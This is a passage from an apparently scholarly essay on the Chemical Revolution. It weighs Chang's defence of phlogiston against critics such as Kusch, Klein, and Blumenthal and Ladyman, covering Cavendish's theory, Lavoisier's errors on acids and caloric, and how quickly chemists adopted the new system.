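| Steam passed over hot iron | M + (H + O) → (M + O) + H | (E + φ) + 2W → (E + W) + (W + φ) | 3Fe + 4H₂O → Fe₃O₄ + 4H₂ |

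Writing W − φ for oxygen, W + φ for hydrogen and E + φ for the metal turns Lavoisier's column into Cavendish's. If phlogiston weighs next to nothing, the weights balance in both columns, so more accurate weighing would not have shown which was right. Cavendish recognised this, writing in a passage Chang quotes that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest". He stayed with phlogiston because he thought it explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory did.

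Cavendish did have to accept that if phlogiston weighs almost nothing, both gases are almost entirely water by weight, though neither looks or behaves like water. Blumenthal and Ladyman object that he had no direct experimental evidence of water in them. Lavoisier could collect and weigh both of his ingredients of water separately, and nobody could do this with phlogiston. This was a real advantage for Lavoisier, but a smaller one than it looks, because nobody could collect his caloric either.

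The experiments did rule out particular theories. In *On Apparently "Crucial" Experiments and Theory Choice in Chemistry*, Blumenthal and Ladyman argue that two experiments of the period were crucial in the sense that they decided in favour of one among selected testable hypotheses. In a similarly limited sense, the lead-calx experiment was decisive against the idea that inflammable air is pure phlogiston, and experiments in sealed vessels were decisive against Scheele's theory. Neither result counted against Cavendish's theory of 1784.

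### Why a calx weighs more than its metal

Phlogistonists had been trying for much longer to explain why a calx is heavier than its metal. One of Stahl's answers was that the calx is denser, although Robert Boyle had already known that calxes are less dense than metals. In 1764 a writer named Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is naturally light, so a metal weighs less when it contains phlogiston. A critic replied that this contradicted every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation. Guyton de Morveau, who showed in 1772 that all the metals he tested gain weight when calcined, suggested that phlogiston makes a metal lighter because phlogiston is lighter than air, but this persuaded few people.

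Cavendish had made the problem worse in 1766, when he suggested that inflammable air was phlogiston and measured its density. The gas was very light, but it had weight, so a metal that lost it should have become lighter.

By 1774 Priestley had a better explanation of why metals gain weight when they turn into calx. He heated red lead, collected a gas and a little water, and concluded that these "must certainly be the cause of the addition of weight in the calx". From then on most phlogistonists said that the metal exchanges its phlogiston for something heavier, but they disagreed about what. Cavendish said it was water, Kirwan said it was fixed air, and Priestley proposed each at different times.

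The exchange accounts for the weight, but Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that by accepting it, the phlogistonists gave up their main reason for believing in phlogiston. Stahl had inferred phlogiston from the apparent passage of something from one body to another in calcination and reduction. Once chemists had found a gas that passes between them, and had shown that its weight accounts for the change, they no longer needed a second, undetected substance to explain the transfer, although phlogiston could still have moved in the opposite direction. This is a better argument against phlogiston than the popular one about negative weight. Phlogistonists could still appeal to the heat and light of fires, which the weight of Lavoisier's gas did not explain.

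### Chang's comparison

Chang complains that historians and philosophers list only the faults of phlogiston theory. He says they must also list the faults of Lavoisier's theory, because what matters is whether phlogiston theory was worse.

In *Is Water H2O?* Chang first compares the two sides by the problems they worked on. As Kusch summarises it, both wanted to understand combustion, calcination and reduction. Phlogistonists also cared about the weather, which mattered little to Lavoisier's side, but they cared less than his side did about the chemistry of salts. Chang finds that each side tended to have good solutions to the problems it thought important.

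Chang argues that Lavoisier's side put simplicity, novelty and monism first, while phlogistonists preferred completeness, pluralism and a cautious attachment to existing knowledge. Completeness could mean accounting for details like those Priestley recorded when he passed "nitrous vapour" into distilled water, which grew warm, sparkled, turned blue, then green, and finally took on a yellowish tinge. Lavoisier and his colleagues ignored such reports, which would bother a chemist who wanted a theory to cover everything in the laboratory, while one who wanted a few clear principles would leave them for later. Chang sees no neutral way to rank the two sets of values and concludes that science should keep both.

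Chang's comparison of values is persuasive for simplicity and completeness, which scientists still trade off against each other, but less so for monism and pluralism. A chemist who already values having several systems will want to keep both the phlogiston and oxygen systems, so counting pluralism among the values assumes part of Chang's conclusion.

Chang's case is stronger on Lavoisier's mistakes, because they concerned problems that Lavoisier himself thought important. Lavoisier was so sure that every acid contains oxygen that he listed a "muriatic radical", the substance he thought would remain after removing the oxygen from muriatic (hydrochloric) acid. Cavendish objected in 1784 that nobody could make this acid lose its acidity by removing oxygen. Lavoisier expected better techniques to succeed, but they never did. By the end of the decade his ally Claude-Louis Berthollet had concluded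 that prussic acid contains no oxygen either.

Caloric caused problems for Lavoisier's theory of burning. In that theory, a fire gives out heat only because a gas becomes part of a liquid or a solid and releases its caloric. But burning charcoal gives plenty of heat although its product is a gas. Berthollet himself raised the case of gunpowder, which burns without any air because it contains its own oxygen, already in a solid. Chemists also found that many substances burn in chlorine, with no oxygen gas present. Morris, in *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory*, denies that caloric was an "omittable appendage" to Lavoisier's chemistry, though Lavoisier's defenders sometimes treat it as optional.

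Blumenthal and Ladyman reply that chemists could correct these errors without giving up the rest of Lavoisier's system. Berthollet proposed in 1789 that an acid is a substance that unites with a base to form a salt, a definition that does not mention oxygen. Lavoisier wrote in his textbook that nobody had to think of caloric as a real substance. The phlogistonists did not explain acids any better. The Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman thought that phlogiston caused acidity, while Priestley came to think that it caused alkalinity, the opposite property.

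Both sides therefore made serious errors, but Lavoisier's errors, caloric and his theory of acids, could be removed without losing his account of what water, calxes and fixed air consist of. Removing phlogiston from Cavendish's chemistry leaves little that Lavoisier would have disputed. Chang is right, however, that Lavoisier explained fire poorly, and that phlogistonists were entitled to regard fire as the main thing a theory of combustion should explain.

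### Musgrave and the test of prediction

Chang thinks the philosopher Alan Musgrave made the best case for the switch, in 1976. As Chang explains it, Musgrave borrowed his standard from Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme by whether it successfully predicts new facts. On Lakatos's view, if a programme's supporters only adjust it to fit facts discovered by others, it is degenerating and scientists should leave it. On Musgrave's account, phlogiston theory met this standard as late as 1783, when Priestley correctly predicted that inflammable air would turn calx into metal, but after that the phlogistonists only made adjustments. Lavoisier, by contrast, could predict that Priestley's jar had contained water, and that iron filings left in water would rust and release hydrogen, which they did.

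Chang answers that Lavoisier's idea about water was itself an adjustment. Lavoisier had predicted an acid and changed his mind after hearing of Cavendish's result. Both successful predictions also follow from Cavendish's theory, and Cavendish probably influenced Priestley's decision to repeat the experiment over mercury more than Lavoisier did. Lavoisier's confident prediction about muriatic acid failed.

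This answer succeeds for the years just after 1783 because, as the bookkeeping above shows, Cavendish could deduce whatever Lavoisier could about metals, calxes, water and the two gases. Chang adds that he knows of no other important new predictions from Lavoisier's side after 1783. He may be too quick here, since Blumenthal and Ladyman claim that after 1787 the new theory predicted new compounds on an unprecedented scale. That would be what Musgrave needs, but they support this claim mainly with general testimony about how fast chemistry advanced after 1789. A list of compounds that chemists had predicted and then made would be much better evidence.

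### Kitcher and the failure of Kirwan

Philip Kitcher argued in 1993 that new evidence in the 1780s left the phlogistonists with theories too convoluted to defend. His main example is Kirwan, who agreed with Priestley's earlier view that inflammable air is phlogiston. Kirwan thought that when a metal becomes a calx, its phlogiston joins with dephlogisticated air to form fixed air, which stays in the calx and adds to its weight. This let him accept the weights Lavoisier measured in the gun-barrel experiment.

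But Cavendish had exploded these same two gases together and got water. Kirwan replied that the gases form water at high temperatures and fixed air at low ones. If calxes contained fixed air, however, heating them should have driven it out, and experimenters found none at any temperature unless the sample was contaminated with carbon. We now know that fixed air is carbon dioxide, which can't be made from hydrogen and oxygen alone.

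Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated Kirwan's book into French, and her husband Antoine and his allies published replies to each chapter. Their central objection, which Cavendish had already made, was that Kirwan had no experiment to show fixed air forming in this way. Kirwan gave the same reason when he conceded defeat in 1791, saying that he knew "of no clear and decisive experiment" that showed it.

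Chang accepts that Kirwan was right to give up phlogiston. He objects to Kitcher's claim that the rest of the story is "more of the same", because Kitcher does not examine Cavendish's theory of 1784, in which Chang could find no contradictions. This is a fair reply to Kitcher, since the failure of one phlogiston theory does not show that another failed. It also makes Chang's case depend heavily on Cavendish.

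### Pyle and simplicity

Andrew Pyle argued in 2000 that by the end of the eighteenth century the real choice was between Lavoisier's theory and compromise theories that accepted oxygen but kept phlogiston. He said Lavoisier's was simpler because it explained combustion with three factors, while the compromises needed four. Chang takes the three to be the fuel, the oxygen base and caloric, with phlogiston as the fourth. He replies that some phlogistonists explained heat by phlogiston, without caloric, while Lavoisier also had a separate substance of light. Counted this way, Lavoisier has four factors and these phlogistonists have three. Chang also doubts that chemists should choose a fundamental theory because it has one substance fewer.

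Chang has the better argument here. If the best system were the one with the fewest basic substances, chemists should have gone back to Stahl's, which had only four principles.

Pyle also repeats Lavoisier's complaint that phlogiston meant whatever its supporters wanted it to mean. Blumenthal (2013), in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, quotes Lavoisier calling it "a veritable Proteus", after the sea god who could change his shape. Chang answers that disagreement among phlogistonists does not make any one of them irrational, just as quarrels among Christians give a Christian no reason to become a Scientologist. This defence works better for Cavendish than for Priestley, who kept changing his own account. Priestley said in 1775 that dephlogisticated air consisted of nitrous acid and earth with some phlogiston, in 1777 that it was mostly earth, and in 1790 that about nine-tenths of it seemed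 to be water. People may change their minds as they learn more, but if the theory allowed all these answers, it gave him little information about the gas.

### Blumenthal and Ladyman's comparison

Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman, philosophers at Bristol, supply much of what Kitcher left out. In two papers, they examine the main phlogiston theories one at a time and then compare them with Lavoisier's as things stood in 1790–91. They conclude that a careful comparison was by then "overwhelmingly in favour of the new chemistry".

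Blumenthal and Ladyman directly contradict Chang about Cavendish. In 1784 Cavendish said that adding dephlogisticated air to a body amounts to removing its phlogiston and adding water. In 1785 he said that removing this air from a substance amounts to adding phlogiston, and he didn't mention the water. They report that he admitted in print that his two explanations were not fully consistent. He also left open whether inflammable air might be pure phlogiston after all, and he kept an account of acids, mostly Stahl's, that they say was incompatible with his new account of the gases.

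A defender of Cavendish could repair the first two faults by keeping the 1784 rule and dropping the alternatives. The third fault is more serious, because acids were among the substances that chemists used and studied most. Cavendish doesn't seem to have made these repairs. He never renounced phlogiston in public, but he had given it up privately by January 1787.

The wider comparison covers calcination, water, acids, heat and several gases. On most of these topics the phlogistonists had several incompatible theories, most of which depended on ingredients that nobody could collect or measure. Lavoisier's side had one account of composition that covered the known substances and could be tested by other chemists through weighing. Priestley, Cavendish and Kirwan were also trying to say what gases, calxes and acids consist of, so the comparison does not rest on values that only Lavoisier's supporters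 held. Chang's point about different problems and values is therefore a weak defence here.

Some of Blumenthal and Ladyman's comparison is less fair. They say that the new chemistry was simpler than the phlogiston theories taken together, but any group of rival theories would fail that test. They also admit that Lavoisier's theory of heat was "clearly questionable" and say only that no phlogistonist had a viable alternative. They describe what a chemist could have concluded with plenty of time, few prejudices and access to all the publications, but most chemists were not in that position.

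Even with these reservations, they make it hard to deny that chemists had a clear reason to prefer Lavoisier's theory by 1791. Chang's position is easier to defend for the earlier years, because they place the turning point in 1785 and accept that the comparison was less clear before then. Cavendish's judgement in 1784 that phlogiston did at least as well was therefore reasonable. One can also agree that Lavoisier's theory was better in 1791 and still think that some chemists should have gone on working with phlogiston.

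Blumenthal and Ladyman add that anyone who defends phlogiston with Cavendish's theory in such a comparison must defend all of it, including his views on acids, and may not combine his account of water with Priestley's or Scheele's account of something else. Chang says in his book that he compares Lavoisier's system with "the best versions of the phlogistonist system". This wording implies that these chemists shared a system and that each had a version of it.

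## Were there two rival systems to choose between?

Chemists at the time saw two sides. Blumenthal reports that a quarrel broke out between phlogistians and antiphlogistians after Lavoisier attacked phlogiston openly in 1785. Priestley thought that nothing in "all the history of philosophy" had aroused more "zeal and emulation". But Chang wants scientists to preserve ways of doing chemistry, and the phlogistians may have shared an opponent without sharing a way of doing chemistry. Kusch thinks that phlogiston chemistry was too varied to count as one system. The historian Ursula Klein (2015), in *A Revolution that never happened*, argues that the later phlogistians had too much in common with Lavoisier to count as his deep rivals.

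### Principlism and compositionism

Chang bases the division on two ways of thinking about matter, which he calls principlism and compositionism. A principlist explains the properties of substances by a few active principles in them. Phlogiston, for example, was supposed to make metals shiny and charcoal flammable. A compositionist explains a substance by its parts, which chemists can find by taking it apart and weighing the pieces. The compositionist also treats all elements as equally basic, whereas the principlist thinks that weightless principles act on passive matter. In passages that Klein quotes, Chang calls phlogiston chemistry an instance of principlism and Lavoisier's chemistry one of compositionism, and says the two differed sharply over what substances fundamentally are.

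Chang uses this division to explain why Lavoisier won. He argues that chemists had been moving towards compositionism for decades and that Lavoisier's system suited this trend better, so his victory was only "a ripple riding on a large wave". Chang can then explain why chemists dropped phlogiston without saying that the experiments required it. Kusch thinks Chang also uses the division to argue that outlooks this basic are hard to support by evidence, so the success of one would not refute the other.

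Chang's own descriptions of the two sides weaken this explanation. He places Lavoisier "uncomfortably between principlism and compositionism", with reason, because Lavoisier held that oxygen makes acids acid and that caloric turns liquids into gases. Chang says that the phlogistonists also mixed the two outlooks, but in their case he speaks of "compositionist corruption" and blames it for their collapse. Kusch asks why the same mixture should have helped one side and ruined the other. Chang could answer that the mixture did Lavoisier less harm because Lavoisier's followers could stop calling oxygen the acid-maker and keep the rest of his chemistry. But that answer relies on the particular merits of Lavoisier's system rather than on the trend.

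Kusch also points out that Robert Siegfried, the historian whom Chang relies on here, explained the victory differently. According to Siegfried, Lavoisier took scattered older ideas about composition and reorganised them around the conservation of weight, detailed measurement, new names and the concept of a simple substance. If so, the wave was largely Lavoisier's own work, and historians still have to explain why other chemists joined it.

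### One word for several substances

Chang requires a system of practice to be a coherent set of activities. Kusch argues that the practices of Stahl, the French chemists who followed him and the British chemists who studied gases never formed such a set. They belonged to different experimental traditions with different goals.

Kim shows how much the meaning of the word varied even within France. Around 1705 Wilhelm Homberg, a chemist at the Paris Academy, calcined antimony under a large burning glass and found that it gained weight. He thought nothing but sunlight had touched the metal, so he concluded that the calx had absorbed light, and he identified this light with the "sulphur principle" in all bodies. His colleague Geoffroy used the same term for an oily substance that chemists extracted from plants and minerals, and in 1720 he equated it with Stahl's phlogiston. Herman Boerhaave,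 a popular teacher of chemistry and medicine at Leiden, then defined fire by what a thermometer measures. His fire was weightless and made bodies expand, and he left phlogiston out of his account. The Paris lecturers Rouelle and Macquer tried to combine these ideas. Kim finds the result incoherent and concludes that by the 1760s phlogiston existed in France mainly in texts, with little connection to research at the time.

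British chemists meanwhile changed what phlogiston meant. Stewart (2012), in *The Reality of Phlogiston in Great Britain*, describes how Kirwan identified it with a gas that he could collect and weigh. Stahl had thought phlogiston was the material of fire, but Kirwan thought it repelled fire, heat and light. He and the Scottish-trained chemist Adair Crawford explained the heat of a fire by heat capacity, the heat needed to warm a substance by one degree. Taking common air as 1, Crawford gave dephlogisticated air a capacity of 4.6. In their theory, when this air takes up phlogiston from a burning body, its capacity falls and it must release heat. Kirwan therefore thought a fire's heat came from the air, as Lavoisier did and Stahl had not.

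The table gives eight chemists' accounts. William Cullen taught at Edinburgh. Martin Heinrich Klaproth analysed minerals in Berlin and was the best-known German chemist of his day.

| Chemist | Date | What phlogiston was |
|---|---|---|
| Stahl | 1718 | The fire material in everything that burns |
| Geoffroy | 1720 | An oily substance |
| Macquer | 1749 | Fire that has become fixed in a body |
| Cullen | 1765 | A compound of an acid and an unbreathable air |
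| Scheele | 1777 | An ingredient of heat and of light |
| Kirwan | 1782 | Inflammable air, once free of other substances |
| Cavendish | 1784 | What turns water into inflammable air |
| Klaproth | 1789 | What forms inflammable air with the matter of fire |

People noticed the change at the time. Kirwan wrote that phlogiston had once been "a mere hypothetical substance". In the preface to her translation of his book, Marie-Anne Lavoisier said that some chemists had kept the word while "giving it another signification", and she named Kirwan as the main example.

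Kusch and Stewart both cite Frederic Holmes's conclusion from this. Holmes argued that Priestley's phlogiston had so little to do with Stahl's that Lavoisier's chemistry was competing with another new research programme, not overthrowing an established theory. Kusch uses this against Chang, but it partly helps Chang, since it means that Lavoisier did have a serious rival. However, Chang cannot credit British chemists with everything that Stahl and Geoffroy had explained, because Stahl and Geoffroy's phlogiston was a different substance.

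### Did Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley share a system?

Kusch thinks that even the British programme was too divided to be a system. Cavendish rejected Kirwan's whole theory because it lacked an experiment in which fixed air formed, and Priestley agreed first with Kirwan and then with Cavendish. According to Kusch, Priestley also accepted Lavoisier's theory of acids from 1788 and accepted from 1796 that metals combine with oxygen, but he still believed in phlogiston. It is hard to say which of Chang's two systems he was practising by then.

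These are differences of belief, though, and Chang defines a system by what people do and what they hope to achieve by it. By that test the three men had a good deal in common, since they all made gases, collected them and compared their properties, but Lavoisier did the same. Stewart says that by 1783 Kirwan, Cavendish and Lavoisier would all have recognised inflammable air as a very light and explosive gas released when acids act on metals. They disagreed only about what it was. Kirwan said it was phlogiston, Cavendish said phlogiston and water, and Lavoisier said hydrogen and caloric.

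This creates a difficulty for Chang beyond Kusch's objection. Cavendish and Kirwan had different systems if beliefs about the gas are enough to separate systems. But if shared laboratory work is enough to put them in the same system, Lavoisier seems to belong to it too. All four men wanted to know what gases, calxes and acids consist of, so Chang would struggle to separate Lavoisier from the others by his aims.

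### Geoffroy's table

Klein, of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, believes that chemists had settled on a common view of substances long before the dispute over phlogiston. She starts with the older view, going back to Aristotle, that a handful of elements generated all natural substances. On that view the elements were causes that ranked above the things they produced, and nobody expected to handle them.

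During the seventeenth century, chemists made more and more salts by combining acids with metals, alkalis or earths, and learned to recover the ingredients. Metalworkers did the same with alloys. Both groups noticed that some pairs of substances combine more readily than others, a tendency they called affinity. In 1718 Geoffroy collected these affinities in a table. It has sixteen substances along the top, and under each it lists the substances that combine with it, from strongest affinity to weakest. The column for acids, for example, lists fixed alkali, volatile alkali, earths and metals in that order. From this order, a chemist who has dissolved a metal in acid can predict that adding an alkali will drive the metal out.

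Klein argues that Geoffroy treated everything in the table alike. Chemists believed that metals were compounds and that acids were fairly simple, but the table ranks them in the same way because a chemist could use either as an ingredient and then recover it. She calls this a "flat ontology", meaning an account of what kinds of things exist that includes only ordinary substances, some simpler than others, and no higher causes.

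Phlogiston was in the table too, as Geoffroy's oily principle. He placed it directly under vitriolic (sulphuric) acid, which meant that it had a stronger affinity for that acid than any alkali had. Kim describes how he used this to solve a puzzle set by Stahl, who had challenged chemists to separate vitriolic acid from salt of tartar, the strongest alkali, in a moment and "in the palm of a hand". No other acid or alkali seemed able to do it. Geoffroy melted the compound with inflammable matter, dissolved the product in water, added a weak acid and obtained sulphur. He explained that phlogiston had taken the acid from the alkali and formed sulphur with it. Chemists already gave the same kind of explanation for how an alkali displaces a metal.

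Later phlogistonists went further. Bergman, for example, calculated how much phlogiston each metal contained. Klein concludes that by the middle of the eighteenth century at the latest, chemists were treating phlogiston as one component among others, an approach Chang calls compositionism.

She also denies that only phlogistonists explained properties by ingredients. Lavoisier thought that oxygen gave acids their taste. She says this kind of thinking didn't require a tradition going back to Aristotle, because everyone knows that a cake's taste depends on its ingredients. Compositionists could not ignore properties either. It would be circular to identify a salt only as the product of a certain acid and base, and the acid and base only as the things that produce the salt. Chemists, including Lavoisier, avoided this by also recording colour, smell, taste and specific weight.

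### What Lavoisier changed

Klein then compares the phlogistonists' classification of substances with the one that Lavoisier and his allies published in 1787. Phlogistonists had regarded metals, sulphur and phosphorus as compounds, and calxes and the acids of sulphur and phosphorus as simpler. Lavoisier reversed this, but both classifications treated salts and alloys as compounds and alkalis and earths as simple. In earlier work, Klein and Wolfgang Lefèvre found that they could turn either classification into the other by moving two groups of substances.

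Lavoisier also explained reactions in the same way as the phlogistonists, by saying that the components of substances separate and recombine according to their affinities. Klein adds that both sides still had an invisible cause of heat and flame. In her view caloric, more than oxygen, was Lavoisier's substitute for phlogiston, because he used it to explain fire. Kim similarly thinks that caloric replaced phlogiston as the most subtle of fluids. The comparison holds for some versions of phlogiston but not for Kirwan's, which had weight and repelled heat. Klein mentions Kirwan's and Crawford's views on heat only in a footnote, as slightly different explanations.

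She counts 27 hypothetical substances in Lavoisier's system and only two, phlogiston and the matter of heat, in his opponents' system. The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because Lavoisier inferred 21 of the 27 from one analogy. Sulphur and phosphorus each form an acid with oxygen, so he supposed that each of the remaining acids must contain some substance that oxygen had made acid. Chemists could test that guess one acid at a time. But the count supports Klein's claim that Lavoisier made chemistry more theoretical, contrary to his reputation for sticking to facts.

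Klein says that phlogistonists, particularly in Sweden and Germany, had introduced quantitative analysis because they worked closely with mines and smelters. Klaproth sometimes checked that the weights before and after a reaction were equal. Lavoisier's measurements were more precise because he was rich enough to buy better instruments.

Klein concludes that the change was a reform within part of chemistry, not a revolution. Lavoisier's classification did not cover ores, stones, or any plant or animal substances except acids. Because the two sides shared so much, she says, chemists could easily move from one to the other.

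Much depends here on what counts as a revolution. Klein reserves the word for radical changes in ontology, types of explanation and methods. *What was revolutionary about the Chemical Revolution?* (2016) defends the opposite view, that Lavoisier and his allies set out to make a revolution and succeeded, as much through new apparatus, experimental methods and language as through new theories. For Chang's purposes, the size of the disagreement matters more than the word, and people who share an ontology can still disagree greatly. Two astronomers, for example, may agree that the sun and the earth are ordinary bodies but disagree about which of them moves.

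### Easier to teach

Even if switching was easy, Klein has to explain why nearly everyone switched to Lavoisier's system. She suggests that it was easier to teach. By the 1780s each phlogistonist had his own theory of gases and of how phlogiston was related to heat, which made the subject hard to present clearly to beginners. Lavoisier offered a single consistent account. He and his allies were also the first to produce names for substances based on their composition, which chemists had long wanted. Klaproth had tried to devise such names, but the phlogistonists were unlikely to agree on a set because they disagreed about what substances were composed of.

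Klein also uses Klaproth as her example of a convert. In 1792 the Prussian academy asked him to assess Lavoisier's textbook. He replied that he could not choose between the systems until he had instruments precise enough to repeat the production of water. As far as she knows, Klaproth never did the experiment, but by 1807 at the latest he was using Lavoisier's system in his lectures.

It is plausible that ease of teaching helped Lavoisier's system spread across Europe, but Klaproth's case is weak evidence for this. He was only one lecturer, and his teaching the system does not show that he adopted it because it was easy to teach. Teaching also raises a problem that Chang's list of benefits leaves out. Students have limited time, so if a field maintains several systems, its teachers must either teach all of them badly or divide the students among them. Ease of teaching is still no reason to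 think a theory true, and a chemist could have taught beginners Lavoisier's system and gone on using phlogiston in research.

### Chang gives up one difference and keeps another

Chang replied to both critics in "The Chemical Revolution revisited", in the same 2015 issue of *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*. He grants Klein's point that Lavoisier did not drastically change chemists' ontology, but he maintains that the two sides' methods were incommensurable. The concession fits his earlier argument, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, that when philosophers cannot make sense of an event, the fault may lie in how historians have described it.

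The concession is also large, because Chang had said in *Is Water H2O?* that the two systems contained sharply different doctrines about what substances fundamentally are. Without that difference, he has to show that phlogistonists and Lavoisier lacked a common way of judging results.

Some evidence favours Chang, such as the phlogistonists' doubts that the weights had to balance when the two gases form water. Klein herself says that Klaproth, unlike Lavoisier, never used balanced weights to argue for a new theory. But she finds no evidence for Chang's earlier claim that phlogistonists disregarded weight *because* they were principlists, and Bergman's calculations count against it. Holmes, whom Kusch quotes, found that by the mid-1770s even Priestley agreed that weights should decide questions of composition. Priestley had less practice at such measurements and could not get stable results,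 but this does not mean he rejected the method. The evidence suggests that the two sides shared many standards but gave them different importance, which falls short of incommensurability.

### Jacoby's single practice

In *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, the philosopher Franklin Jacoby builds on this common ground to argue that phlogistonists and their opponents belonged to one practice, because they shared enough concepts, problems and explanations to answer one another. He thinks they had different perspectives within that practice, meaning that they used and ranked evidence differently depending on their expertise and historical situation.

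Kirwan's *Essay on Phlogiston* supports him. Kirwan listed the points still in dispute, such as whether sulphur, charcoal and metals contain the inflammable principle, and tried to settle them by experiment. He also argued from Lavoisier's own table of affinities, in which charcoal attracts oxygen more strongly than iron does. Charcoal should therefore decompose water more readily. But charcoal in boiling water produced no inflammable air, while damp iron gave it off even at ordinary temperatures. Kirwan inferred that the gas came from the iron. Whether or not the inference was sound, he was using premises that Lavoisier accepted, which would have been pointless if the two men shared no standards.

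Jacoby also thinks the dispute had a rational solution. Many chemists on both sides trusted the balance, so it would have been hard for them to go on doubting Lavoisier's results. He compares Lavoisier's gun-barrel experiment with Kirwan's and Priestley's replies to it, and judges that Lavoisier handled the evidence more consistently with scientific norms. Jacoby therefore rejects Chang's incommensurability, and he does not need Kusch's social factors to explain how the dispute ended. He is closer to Klein, though he sees more change than she does.

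His appeal to the balance is not enough, because Cavendish's 1784 theory also fitted the weights measured in the gun-barrel experiment. Blumenthal and Ladyman's comparison across many substances is a stronger argument for Lavoisier. Chemists could make such a comparison only because they had as much in common as Jacoby says.

### What is left to preserve

If Kusch is right, "chemists gave up phlogiston too early" is several claims about different theories, and each needs its own defence. Chang accepts that Kirwan was right to give up his theory. Cavendish's theory is a better candidate for one abandoned too early, but Cavendish had privately given it up within three years, so somebody else would have had to repair it and train students in it. On Kusch's view, Chang also cannot combine the merits of different theories. Kusch notes that Chang's hopes for what phlogiston might have contributed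 to later physics depend on a weightless fluid, whereas Kirwan's phlogiston was a gas with measurable weight.

A pluralist could welcome the variety and say that chemistry lost several systems instead of one because of Lavoisier's success. But following Chang's advice would then take more resources, and chemists would have to decide which systems to keep.

If Klein is right, preserving phlogiston would have been much easier. Some late phlogistonists accepted that a burning body takes in oxygen and added only that it gives off phlogiston at the same time. Chemists could have kept this hypothesis within ordinary chemistry without supporting a separate school. Chang asks for more than that, because even a monist can keep a doubtful hypothesis in mind. Chemists would also have lost less by dropping phlogiston, since they could restate most of what phlogistonists knew in Lavoisier's terms, except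 the explanation of why metals are alike.

The amount of overlap between the systems also affects which of Chang's benefits chemists could have expected. Toleration helps most when systems differ deeply, because each can then do something the others cannot. The benefits of interaction require people in different systems to understand and use one another's work. Lavoisier could adopt Priestley's new gas because he could make and test it the same way Priestley had. This borrowing is Chang's best example of a benefit from the episode, and it was possible only because the two men's methods were not incommensurable in the way Chang maintains.

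## How fast did chemists change sides, and were their reasons good?

If many competent chemists knew Lavoisier's evidence and still refused to follow him, the evidence was probably not decisive. Chang thinks many did. He told the magazine Chemistry World that the revolution as people know it "never really happened", and he supports this with a list of respected men who never joined Lavoisier's side or later opposed it. Kusch thinks the list is misleading. He says the great majority of chemists changed sides and had good reasons to.

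### Who held out?

Chang divides the dissenters into three groups. The die-hards never gave up phlogiston. The fence-sitters either refused to choose between the theories or combined parts of both. The new opponents, most of them younger, knew that Lavoisier had won but rejected parts of his chemistry, usually for reasons unconnected with phlogiston. The table lists the 26 names from *Is Water H2O?*, as Kusch reprints them, with the year each man died.

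| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Die-hards | James Hutton (1797), Jean-André De Luc (1817), Antoine Baumé (1804), Johann Christian Wiegleb (1800), Joseph Priestley (1804), Torbern Bergman (1784), James Watt (1819), Balthazar-Georges Sage (1824), Carl Wilhelm Scheele (1786), Jean-Claude Delamétherie (1817), Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1829), Adair Crawford (1795), Johann Friedrich Westrumb (1819), Robert Harrington (1837) |
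| Fence-sitters | Pierre-Joseph Macquer (1784), Henry Cavendish (1810), Georg Christoph Lichtenberg (1799), Lorenz Crell (1816), Claude-Louis Berthollet (1822), Johan Gadolin (1852), Friedrich Gren (1798) |
| New opponents | Count Rumford (1814), George Smith Gibbes (1851), Thomas Thomson (1852), Johann Wilhelm Ritter (1810), Humphry Davy (1829) |

These men had different concerns. De Luc objected to the new chemistry because his theory of rain required air to turn into water. Hutton, the Scottish geologist, believed that phlogiston circulates through nature, much as ecologists now say carbon does. Lichtenberg thought that nobody yet knew enough to decide, and he resented the new chemical names because they forced people to choose early.

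Chang infers that philosophers have been trying to explain why almost every chemist in Europe changed sides within a few years, when that did not happen. They could not find a strong enough reason. Chang thinks Lavoisier's arguments were excellent but not decisive, so it is unsurprising that they persuaded some chemists and not others. He also points out that the new opponents appeared before the die-hards had gone, so chemists never unanimously supported Lavoisier's whole system. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel not to use the word "caloric" for the invisible heat rays he had found in sunlight because, he said, the French system "already totters on its base".

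A list of dissenters doesn't show how common dissent was unless we also have a total. Kusch takes one for France from the historian Carleton Perrin, who found that 45 French authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, the year of Lavoisier's textbook. Another 24 declared their support during the 1790s, and 6 continued to resist. So 60 per cent of these 75 authors had sided with Lavoisier by 1789, and 92 per cent eventually did. According to Blumenthal, French chemists felt a general sense of crisis about phlogiston only after Lavoisier attacked it in 1785, so much of the change in France probably took about four years. Chang's list is compatible with these figures, since the four die-hards on it who worked in France, Baumé, Sage, Delamétherie and Lamarck, could all be among Perrin's six.

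Kusch also objects to particular names on Chang's list, which Chang offers as evidence of resistance after 1789. Bergman and Macquer died in 1784 and Scheele in 1786, and Chang had admitted in 2010 that Scheele did not live long enough to prove himself a die-hard. Berthollet did reject Lavoisier's theory of acids, but he also published attacks on phlogiston and helped write the replies to Kirwan, so it is hard to see why he should count as a fence-sitter rather than a follower of Lavoisier.

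In 1807 Davy complained of the "imperial despotism of oxygen", adapting a common phrase about Napoleon, and considered bringing phlogiston back. Kusch suggests that Davy did this partly out of patriotism, since he dropped the project once the war with France was over. But Davy also argued that chlorine is an element and that muriatic acid contains no oxygen, which ended Lavoisier's theory of acids. Even if he was partly motivated by patriotism, that doesn't weaken the argument. Kusch's better objection is that Chang counts every argument against Lavoisier as an argument for phlogiston. Davy's work on chlorine doesn't show that chemists gave up phlogiston too early, and Chang himself says that most of the new opponents of Lavoisier's chemistry were not phlogistonists.

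Removing the three dead men, the five new opponents and Berthollet leaves 17 names. Kusch would reduce the list further by counting only the "core set", sociologist Harry Collins's term for the few researchers whose views could affect the outcome of a controversy. He leaves out the Germans and Swedes because their debates came five to ten years after the French one, and concludes that Cavendish is the only important fence-sitter left. This is too strict, because Kusch later uses the German debate as his main example of how chemists settled the question, so he should also count the Germans' disagreement before they settled it.

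The change was slower outside France. The first Swedish defence of Lavoisier appeared in 1795, and Gadolin, one of Chang's fence-sitters, published the first textbook in Swedish on Lavoisier's system in 1798. Klein (2015) says that chemists accepted the system over about twenty years after 1789. But Priestley wrote in 1796 that few revolutions in science had been "so great, so sudden, and so general". He had no motive to flatter the winners, but Chang notes that he may have exaggerated his own isolation.

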